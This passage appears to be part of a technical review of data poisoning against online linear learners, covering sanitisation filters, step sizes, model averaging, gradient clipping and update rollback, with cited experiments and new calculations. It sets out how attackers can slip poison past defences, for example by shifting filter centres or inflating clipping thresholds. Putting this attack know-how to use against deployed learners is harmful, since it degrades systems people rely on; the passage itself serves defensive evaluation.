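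A weighted average of points in a convex set, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, is always in the set too. So if some convex set contains all the permitted examples but no point in the direction from the starting weights to the target, no stream can end at the target, whatever the value of K. The filter applies to clean examples as well, so the argument holds wherever in the stream the attacker inserts poison. (Adding a regulariser does not change this if the poison comes last and the target is the exact reverse of the weights at that point, because shrinking the weights leaves the direction to the target the same.)

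If a filter accepts short examples pointing in every direction, the Simplistic attack works as it does against a norm bound. The distance filter accepts such examples when τ is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer class centre. If typical examples of both classes push the weights away from the target, and τ is too small to permit any example that doesn't, the attacker cannot reach the target.

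For the slab, let β = μ₊ − μ₋. A target that reverses the classifier requires β·w to fall. No number of poison points can reach such a target if

τ ≤ β·μ₊ and τ ≤ −β·μ₋

Under these conditions, no permitted example can lower β·w. The Simplistic attack succeeds if τ is larger than the absolute value of either β·μ₊ or β·μ₋. Wang and colleagues also apply the first result to targets that leave β·w unchanged, but their proof does not cover such targets when τ is exactly at one of the limits, so they might be reachable in that case.

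The conditions depend on where the origin lies. Suppose a spam filter has two word features, with class centres (0.8, 0.5) for spam and (0.2, 0.4) for legitimate mail. Then β·μ₋ is 0.16, so −β·μ₋ is negative and no τ satisfies the second condition. Even a typical legitimate message lowers β·w. If the learner first subtracts the midpoint of the two centres from every example, the centres become (0.3, 0.05) and (−0.3, −0.05), and any τ up to 0.185 makes the reversed model unreachable. Wang and colleagues subtracted the overall mean from their data.

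The slab can usually keep more clean data than the distance filter without letting in examples midway between the classes. Suppose the class centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 1, and each of 784 features varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical clean example is then 2.8 from its class centre, so a distance filter that keeps even half the clean examples also lets in examples at the origin. Along the line between the centres, the standard deviation is only 0.1, so a slab can keep 99% of the clean examples and still stop well short of the origin. With nine features, a typical clean example is only 0.3 from its centre, and the distance filter can work too.

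### Unreachable targets and harmful models

A filter that blocks one target model may still allow other harmful ones. The slab filter, for example, doesn't stop an attacker from pushing the weights at right angles to the line between the class centres.

For example, let the centres be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first feature of every clean example equals its label, +1 or −1, and the second is random noise with standard deviation 1. A learner with weights (1, 0) makes no mistakes. A slab with τ = 1 makes the reversed model unreachable, but it accepts the example (0.5, 3) with the label +1 if R is at least 3.05. With a step size of 0.1, about 40 copies of this example change the weights to roughly (1.17, 1), so the learner misclassifies about 12% of clean examples. Poison of this kind never lowers the first weight, so a test that only measures progress towards the reversed model could miss it.

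A trusted labeller has a similar limitation. If the labels follow a linear rule with weights v, the attacker can never lower v·w, where w is the model's weights, and so can't reverse a model that matches the rule. The attacker can still reach any target that raises v·w, including one that also moves the weights far in a direction perpendicular to v. Correctly labelled examples have done harm in practice too. Nelson and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter unusable with dictionary emails that were correctly labelled as spam.

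### Why larger poison points can be slower

Some filters permit examples in the direction of the target but none close to the origin. Wang and colleagues use a one-weight model to show that an attack on a learner with such a filter can be fast, slow or impossible. The weight starts at 0.5, the target is 1 and the step size is 1. A poison point of size x with the label +1 raises the weight by x/(1 + exp(0.5x)), so a single point of size 1.629 moves the weight to the target.

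If every poison point must have size 10, the first raises the weight by only 0.067, because the model is already confident about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs at least 8 points. At size 20, the first point raises the weight by only 0.0009, and the attacker needs at least 551.

The actual numbers are far higher because these minimums assume that every step is as large as the first. Each step makes the model more confident, which makes the next step smaller. Reaching the target through repeated updates takes about 217 points at size 10 and about 1.2 million at size 20.

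At size 2.5, the first point takes the weight to about 1.06, and further copies push it higher. The attacker can't reach the target exactly, but a miss of 0.06 would matter to few attackers.

The attack in this case never changes a prediction, because the weight stays positive throughout. An attacker who wants errors would try to make the weight negative, and large examples do this very well. One example of size −10 with the label +1 takes the weight from 0.5 to −9.4. This case therefore does not justify a filter that blocks small examples.

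### Tasks that are easier to poison than to learn

If an attack is judged on every model in the stream, the attacker must keep counteracting the clean examples, which continue to repair the model after it reaches the target. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks to show how much this repair can vary. In both, the learner starts with all weights at zero, uses a step size of 1 and has a norm bound of 1. The attacker may insert one poison point for every ten clean examples.

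In the easier task, each example has a single feature, +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The learner is right whenever its weight is positive. A poison point can lower a non-negative weight to −0.5 at worst, and one clean example then brings it back to 0.12. While the weight is negative, each further poison point lowers it by at most 0.5, and each clean example raises it by at least 0.5. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed the number of poison points, except for a possible extra error on the first example, so the error rate is at most about 10%. The attacker can reach that limit by inserting a poison point after each clean example until the budget runs out.

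The harder task has 10,000 features. In each clean example, only one is non-zero, and its sign again gives the label. The learner therefore gets information about only one weight from each clean example. Without an attack, it would make about 10,000 errors in the first million examples, one for each weight.

After every ten clean examples, the attacker inserts a poison point that lowers 1,000 non-negative weights. Their sum falls by at least 15.8, while the ten clean examples raise it by at most 5.2. The attacker skips the insertion only when fewer than 1,000 weights are non-negative, and the learner then gets fewer than one in ten examples right. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner is in this state for at least 60% of the stream. They conclude that, with probability above 0.99, it misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples.

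The true figure is probably closer to 90%. A clean example raises a weight by about 0.5, which takes about 16 poison points to undo. To offset ten clean examples, each poison point needs to lower only about 160 weights, and it can lower 1,000.

One task is harder than the other even though both have the same share of poison, step size and norm bound, so a percentage of poison that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another. Word filters resemble the harder task in that each message contains only a few of the possible words.

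### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, distance and slab filters on four datasets. They left out the trusted labeller because they had no suitable labelling rule. In the final-model tests, the attacker added all the poison after the clean stream. In the whole-stream tests, poison made up 10% of the examples and appeared at random positions.

| Dataset | Features | Step size | Clean examples, final-model test | Poison points, final-model test | Total examples, whole-stream test |
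|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 0.05 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 784 | 0.01 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bags and sandals | 784 | 0.01 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the final-model tests, the norm bound was the weakest filter and the slab was potentially the strongest. In theory, the slab could keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples and still make the reversed model unreachable. The attacks mostly failed where the theory ruled out success.

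The attacks also failed at some strict settings where they could in theory have succeeded. Wang and colleagues suspected that the attacker had run out of poison points, so they repeated the test with a step size of 1. The attacks then succeeded at those settings but still failed where the target was unreachable. A filter can therefore look strong in a test only because the steps are small and the attacker has few poison points.

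An attack designed for fixed datasets did little damage against the three filters, even though Wang and colleagues tried up to 100 random orderings of its points. The attack, from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), works well against similar filters when the model trains on all its data at once. Testing with only this attack would have made all three filters seem more effective than they were.

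The slab was also the most effective filter on all four datasets in the whole-stream tests. The distance filter beat the norm bound on every dataset except IMDB. Error rates were highest on IMDB and lowest on Breast Cancer. Under weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on IMDB than there were poison points, which is impossible in the one-feature task. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of poison to 20%, the ranking of the datasets stayed the same. The slab still kept the error rate low, and the distance filter typically kept it below the share of poison.

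Work on fixed datasets found a similar gap between image and text data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined the distance and slab filters and gave them the true class centres. Adding 3% poison to IMDB still raised the error from 12% to 23%, while on MNIST 1s and 7s, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. They attribute the difference to IMDB's many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without separating the classes. (Their version had 89,527 word features instead of 100.)

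*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for normally distributed data. Linear learners can resist poisoning without further defence if the classes are far apart, vary little and leave the attacker only a small feasible set. The filter's success on an easy dataset may therefore be due in large part to the data.

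The evidence for the slab is encouraging but fairly narrow. Two of the three online attacks in the final-model tests aimed at the reversed model, which a strict slab rules out. Only the gradient method from 2018 could find other harmful models, and it can get stuck. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of filters since.

### Choosing the threshold

In the whole-stream tests, the error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Looser filters allowed faster poisoning, and stricter ones discarded too much of the data the learner needed.

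Strict filters can also increase the share of poison in the examples the learner trains on, because they discard clean examples while an attacker who knows the threshold can make all the poison pass. The table gives that share if all the poison passes.

| Clean examples kept | Stream with 10% poison | Stream with 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 70% | 14% | 26% |
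| 50% | 18% | 33% |
| 30% | 27% | 45% |

A stricter filter helps only if it weakens each poison point by more than this. The norm bound in the two constructed tasks is an extreme case. Every clean example there has length 1, so any R below 1 would remove all of them and leave only poison points for training.

Wang and colleagues found the best thresholds by measuring the errors under attack. An operator must choose a threshold before knowing what the attack will be, so 70% to 90% is a reasonable range to start testing rather than a safe setting. The clean examples that a filter discards are the unusual ones. If they come mostly from one group of users, the average error rate may hide the harm to that group.

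### When the filter's own data is poisoned

The guarantees for the distance and slab filters assume that the learner computed the class centres from clean data. In the first version of their study, from 2019, Wang and colleagues also tested the filters without this assumption. The attacker added up to 20 poison points for every 100 clean examples in the set used to build the filter. The poison pulled a class centre towards the origin in the attack on the distance filter, and rotated the line between the centres in the attack on the slab filter.

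At the highest poisoning level, the distance filter failed completely on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and IMDB. The slab filter could still give high accuracy on each dataset with the right threshold, but an operator with a poisoned set might not find it. The 2020 revision omits this test entirely. In the earlier example with 784 features, this much poison could rotate the slab by up to 37 degrees, even if no poison point was longer than a typical clean example.

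Steinhardt and colleagues had already found how much this can matter for models trained on fixed data. When their filter computed the class centres from the poisoned dataset, adding 30% poison raised the error on MNIST 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%, because the attacker could rotate the slab to let in poison points far outside the original one. With the true centres, they could guarantee that the error stayed below about 7%. Even with centres computed from the poisoned data, they could certify that the dataset was safe with up to 5% poison.

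This attack did more damage than the 2019 one partly because it used points that shifted the filter and misled the classifier at the same time. The 2019 attack on the slab was designed only to turn the line as far as possible, so its result is not the worst case.

Koh and colleagues attacked five filters that learn what is normal from a mix of clean and poisoned data, including the distance and slab filters. By adding 3% poison, they raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. They placed poison points close together so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to filters that search for isolated points. Older attacks that were not designed around the filters failed against them.

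Setting the threshold from incoming data creates a further weakness. Suppose a filter always discards the 10% of examples with the highest scores. If 20% of the stream is poison and all of it scores higher than any clean example, half of the poison gets through.

An online learner can avoid some of these problems by computing the centres from data collected before the attack and never changing them. The filter will then discard more and more clean examples if the data drift. If the learner instead updates the centres from the examples it accepts, an attacker can shift them step by step, as Kloft and Laskov did with a running mean.

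Finding clean data to start with is also hard. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean training images, reports that 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison that changed the features but left the labels intact. A single poisoned image in a supposedly clean set of 100 made one kind of detector worse than random. *SAGE* therefore uses a small set in which someone has verified each example as clean or poisoned, and learns from both kinds.

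Recent studies often still leave part of the process unpoisoned. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) poisons up to 10% of the training pool for detectors trained on fixed data, but sets their alarm thresholds with clean data, which it acknowledges may be optimistic. The guarantees that Bose and colleagues calculated for online learners also allow for a filter, but they treat its feasible set as fixed, so they do not cover an attacker who can change the filter.

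*WAPP* (2026) comes closer to a live test. It describes a web firewall that learns from its own traffic which requests to allow. In a synthetic dataset of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, 40 poisoned records passed the first filter. Later checks on whole endpoints and on the permitted characters removed more of the contamination from the learned rules. The full system scored 0.90 for effectiveness against each of five attacker profiles, compared with 0.45 to 0.68 without a filter. The tests also included an attacker who spread poison over several sources and over time to get past the checks. The scores are weak evidence about gradient descent because the system learns rules rather than weights, but it could also be useful there to check what the learner has learned as well as each incoming record.

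One kind of filter ignores examples with extreme gradients and needs no clean reference set. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) analysed a learner that uses this filter in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*. They measured its regret, which is its total loss on the clean examples minus that of the best fixed model. With k outliers, the regret grows by at most an amount proportional to k, and no learner can guarantee a better rate.

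This guarantee is useful if the attacker has a fixed budget, because the extra loss per example vanishes as the stream gets longer. If one example in ten is poison, the extra loss never vanishes. Neither strongly convex losses, such as the regularised logistic loss, nor drawing the examples independently from one distribution removes this limit. Van Erven and colleagues found that a learner can cope with a constant share of outliers if they are exactly the observations in an extreme part of the distribution, but an attacker who knows the filter would choose less extreme examples.

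## Changing step sizes, averaging models and clipping updates

Filters control which examples reach the learner. Other defenses let every example through but limit how much each one can change the model. The learner can take smaller steps, average its recent models, cap the length of each update or undo updates that look suspicious. Most of these methods also slow learning from clean examples.

### Smaller steps

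Halving a constant step size halves the immediate effect of each poison point but makes that effect last about twice as long, because later clean examples also correct the model in smaller steps. Suppose a share ν of a long stream is poison, and every poison point has a gradient of length 1 in the same direction. The influence formula then gives an eventual weight shift of about ν/(λ + h). This shift does not depend on the step size, so smaller steps only delay the damage from a steady attack.

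In a short test, the delay can look like protection. The table assumes 10% poison spread evenly over the stream, with λ = 0.4 and h = 0. (Its figures are new calculations.)

| Step size | Shift after 400 examples | Shift after 4,000 examples | Clean examples needed to halve the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 346 |
| 0.0025 | 0.082 | 0.245 | 693 |

The smaller step seems to prevent 40% of the damage after 400 examples, but only 2% after 4,000. The learner then takes twice as long to recover, and it would take twice as long to follow a genuine change in the data. A tester can reveal this by lengthening the stream while keeping the percentage of poison fixed, then counting the clean examples needed for recovery. Smaller steps help if the number of poisoned points is fixed, since K such points can never move the final weights by more than K times the step size.

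In *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems*, Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024) studied a learner that predicts a number and shrinks its step by a constant factor after every example. The learner uses only the sign of its error, so a very wrong label moves the model no further than a slightly wrong one. They proved that the learner approaches the true model at a nearly exponential rate even if almost half the labels are corrupted.

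This result assumes a different attacker from the 2018 work, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that fast decay was the most vulnerable schedule. In the proof, the labels the attacker may corrupt are chosen at random, so clean labels outnumber bad ones over any long stretch. The attacker cannot alter the features, and the uncorrupted labels contain no noise. Jeong and colleagues say it is still unknown how much corruption the method tolerates if the attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. Such an attacker might corrupt a long run of early labels and leave the learner with steps too small to recover.

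Shrinking the step size also greatly reduces the learner's ability to adapt. In one experiment, the step shrank by 0.003% per example. At that rate, it would be about a ten-trillionth of its original size after a million examples, and the learner could no longer follow any change.

### Averaging the last half of the models

Wang and Chaudhuri suggested that the learner at position t use the average of its models from position t/2 onwards. They conjectured that this would be less vulnerable, but left the question open. Nobody appears to have tested this averaging against their attacks since.

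The influence formula gives a rough idea of what a test would show. The table below shows a new calculation for a learner that takes constant steps of 0.005 with λ = 0.4 on a stream of 400 examples and averages its last 200 models.

| h | Most influential point, last model | Most influential point, average | Best block of 40, last model | Best block of 40, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 | 0.192 | 0.161 |
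| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0027 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | 0.123 | 0.037 |

Averaging works well against poison at the very end of the stream. The last point affects only one of the 200 models, so its influence falls to 1/200 of its original value. With h = 0, the combined influence of the last 40 points falls from 0.192 to 0.020. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can move the poison to the middle of the stream, where a block of 40 points still has an influence of 0.161. Averaging protects better at high curvature, because each point's effect fades before reaching many of the averaged models.

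Averaging helps much less when the poison is spread over the whole stream. With h = 5, the combined influence of 40 evenly spaced poisoned points is about 0.019 with or without averaging.

Averaging even makes early poison slightly more influential, because the average includes older models in which the poison has faded less. The influence of the first 40 points rises from 0.094 to 0.115 under constant steps with h = 0, and from 0.703 to about 0.725 under fast decay. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended averaging partly because fast decay makes the model depend on a few initial points, but every model in the last half of the stream depends on those same points. Their conjecture is plausible for constant steps and late poison, but probably wrong for fast decay.

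The averaging window also grows with the stream, which slows adaptation. If an attack ends at position 100,000, some poisoned models stay in the average until position 200,000. Models outdated by a change in the data stay just as long. A fixed-length window would avoid this, but in a long stream it would dilute late poison less.

To test averaging fairly, the attacker's search has to take it into account. In the backward pass, the search evaluates the gradient of the attacker's goal at the averaged model and adds 1/200 of it at each of the last 200 models. An attack designed for the last model would put its poison at the end. With h = 0, a block of 40 there has about an eighth as much influence on the average as the best-placed block, so testing with this attack would greatly overstate the protection.

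### How much poison gradient descent can absorb

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee for the average of all the models in a run, rather than the last half. Let D be the largest permitted length of the weights, G a bound on the typical length of a clean gradient, and B the most that poison can change any one gradient. Let S be the sum of those changes over the stream. If the loss is convex and the learner uses a constant step of D/((G + B)√T), the expected loss of the averaged model exceeds the best possible loss by at most

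5D(G + B)/(2√T) + 2DS/T

The first term shrinks as the stream gets longer, but the second shrinks only if the total amount of poison grows more slowly than the stream.

For example, let D = 1 and G = 1, and suppose each poison point reverses a gradient of length 1, so B = 2. With 40 poison points in a stream of 400, the bound is 0.775, which is useless because a model with all its weights at zero has a logistic loss of 0.693. In a stream of 40,000, the bound is 0.042 with 40 poison points and 0.44 with 4,000. If 10% of the stream is poison, the bound stays above 0.4 however long the stream is.

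Wang, Mianjy and Arora also constructed a problem on which every algorithm does as badly as their bound, up to a constant factor, so no algorithm can improve much on the bound in general. Van Erven and colleagues found a similar limit for filters that ignore extreme gradients.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not know the learner's random choices, such as the order of the examples, and that clean gradients are correct on average at the current weights. It does not cover a clairvoyant attacker, who can violate the second assumption by choosing early poison with particular later examples in mind.

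The same study extends the guarantee to two-layer networks, but only if they are neither too narrow nor too wide. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of up to 100,000 units, increasing the width kept improving accuracy on clean data, but with poisoned data accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. A larger network that does better on clean data is therefore not necessarily more robust.

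### Clipping each update

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c and leaves its direction unchanged. Each example can then move the weights by at most the step size times c, apart from the regulariser's shrinkage. In the two-word spam filter from the first section, the unfiltered example (1000, 1000) with label −1 changed the weights from 0.5 and −0.3 to about −99.5 and −100.3. With c = 1, the weights would change to 0.409 and −0.359.

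The clipping threshold c needs to be chosen carefully. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that if c is at least the length of the longest clean gradient, clipping never moves a corrupted gradient further from the clean one. A lower threshold also distorts some clean gradients. The most distorted are often from examples the model gets badly wrong, which are the ones that would correct it after an attack.

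However, clipping need not reduce accuracy much on clean data. Das, Nagaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD*, proved that clipped SGD achieves nearly the best possible error on streams where extreme gradients occur naturally, if the gradient noise has finite variance. Their result assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, like that of regularised logistic regression, and does not cover poisoning.

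Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, allowed for poisoned data. They set the clipping threshold at a quantile of the clean gradient lengths and used constant steps. If the share of poisoned data is small enough, the model settles near the best one. Smaller steps cannot remove the remaining error, which depends on that share. When the gradient noise has finite variance, the bound on this error grows roughly with the square root of the share.

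The limit on the fraction of poisoned data can be quite restrictive. For the 2018 learner, with λ = 0.4 and the theoretical maximum curvature of 12.9, the condition fails above about 3% poison, even before allowing for random variation in the gradients. Real data usually have a lower maximum curvature, which would permit more poison.

A real learner also cannot tell which gradients are clean, so Merad and Gaïffas estimate the threshold from recent gradients, both clean and corrupted. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of the last 100 gradient lengths, an attacker who supplies 11 of those 100 examples can raise it at will. Their proof assumes that examples are corrupted at random, which makes such bursts rare, so a tester should create one deliberately.

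### Where clipping and noise failed in tests

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested a training method that clips each example's gradient and can also add random noise. The method was originally designed to protect the privacy of training data. They observed that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions, and hoped the method would reduce both differences.

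The table shows the results of clipping alone for linear classifiers. In the first two attacks, the attacker aimed to lower overall accuracy on images of dresses and coats. In the last two, the attacker aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen example from a set of purchase records.

| Attack | Measure | No clipping | With clipping | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips, 40% poison | Relative loss of accuracy | 2.8% | 1.1% | 4 |
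| Optimised poison, 40% | Relative loss of accuracy | 17.8% | 21.7% | 2 |
| One poison point | Attack success | 46.6% | 9.3% | 0.1 |
| Several poison points | Attack success | 100% | Over 94% | 0.1 to 8 |

Clipping helped against careless attacks and single poison points, but not against the strongest attack on accuracy. Hong and colleagues called that attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poison points were copies of just three images. It is still a fair test of the defence, because a learner that doesn't check for duplicates would accept those copies.

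The attacker could make up for the cap by adding more poison points. The average number needed rose from 1.08 at the loosest threshold to 5.43 at the tightest. A tester who tries only one poison point will therefore overestimate the protection.

Adding noise did not help against either attack aimed at lowering accuracy. At one setting, it reduced the success rate of the attack with several poison points to 7.1%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 cut the success rate of single-point attacks from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise at a different setting gave about the same protection with a 15% loss.

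These models made many passes over their data, so the figures do not carry over directly to a stream. But there is a simple reason to expect little from noise in a linear online learner. The noise averages to zero, so to first order it leaves the average pull of the poison unchanged. It does make the weights wander. With 50 weights, steps of 0.005, λ = 0.4, h = 0 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each part of the gradient, the weights would end up a typical distance of about 0.56 from where they would otherwise be. (This is a new calculation for a long stream.)

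### Undoing suspicious updates

The check on consecutive weight updates in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* is a different kind of protection because it can reverse changes the learner has already made. An alarm does not show which of the last two tasks (batches of data) was poisoned, so the learner discards both updates and returns to the model it had before them.

The paper proves that this can withstand attacks of any size if they are rare. Suppose the attacker poisons K of T tasks, where K stays fixed as T grows. The expected squared distance between the final weights and the true ones is then at most of the order of

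K²/(εT)

Here ε is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm during the run. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the total number of tasks must quadruple to keep the same bound. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% makes the bound ten times as large, because the alarm threshold has to be higher and more poison can pass below it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model is linear and predicts numbers, with squared error as the loss.
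- All tasks share the same true model.
- The attacker changes only labels and does not know the features of future tasks.
- Every direction in the feature space appears in a fixed share of the tasks, so clean data can correct errors in all directions.

The learner in the proof also gives each new task less weight as it accumulates data, much like a learner with 1/t steps. This weighting is sensible if the true model never changes, but would slow adaptation if the model did change.

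In the CIFAR-100 test with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the defended network stayed about as accurate as an unattacked one. This supports the method but not the exact guarantee, because the test raised alarms by comparison with a recent average instead of using the threshold from the proof. K²/T is also 1 in that test, so the bound would not guarantee a small error.

The method fails when attacks are frequent. Ten isolated attacks can make the learner discard about 20 updates, half of them clean, and an attacker who poisons every second task could make it discard nearly all of them. The paper also proves that no method of this general type, which limits how far each task moves the model, can guarantee convergence if the attacker keeps shifting the data in the same direction. In the simplest case, the attacker adds the same amount to every label, so the learner must either fit the labels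 and be wrong by that amount or ignore them and learn nothing.

The paper's second defence is against attackers who poison many tasks, but only with bounded noise that averages to zero. It chooses the penalty on each update to limit the worst damage such noise could do, and it reduced the loss of accuracy in tests on CIFAR-100. An attacker who can push consistently in one direction would have no reason to keep to such noise.

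Using the check on a learner that updates after every example would require grouping the stream into batches first, because the check compares two tasks only along directions that both tasks' features cover, and two single examples usually have none in common. The full version also stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, which is 7,600 for 50 weights but about 360 trillion for 11 million. A network that large would need the approximation that the paper suggests, which takes less memory.
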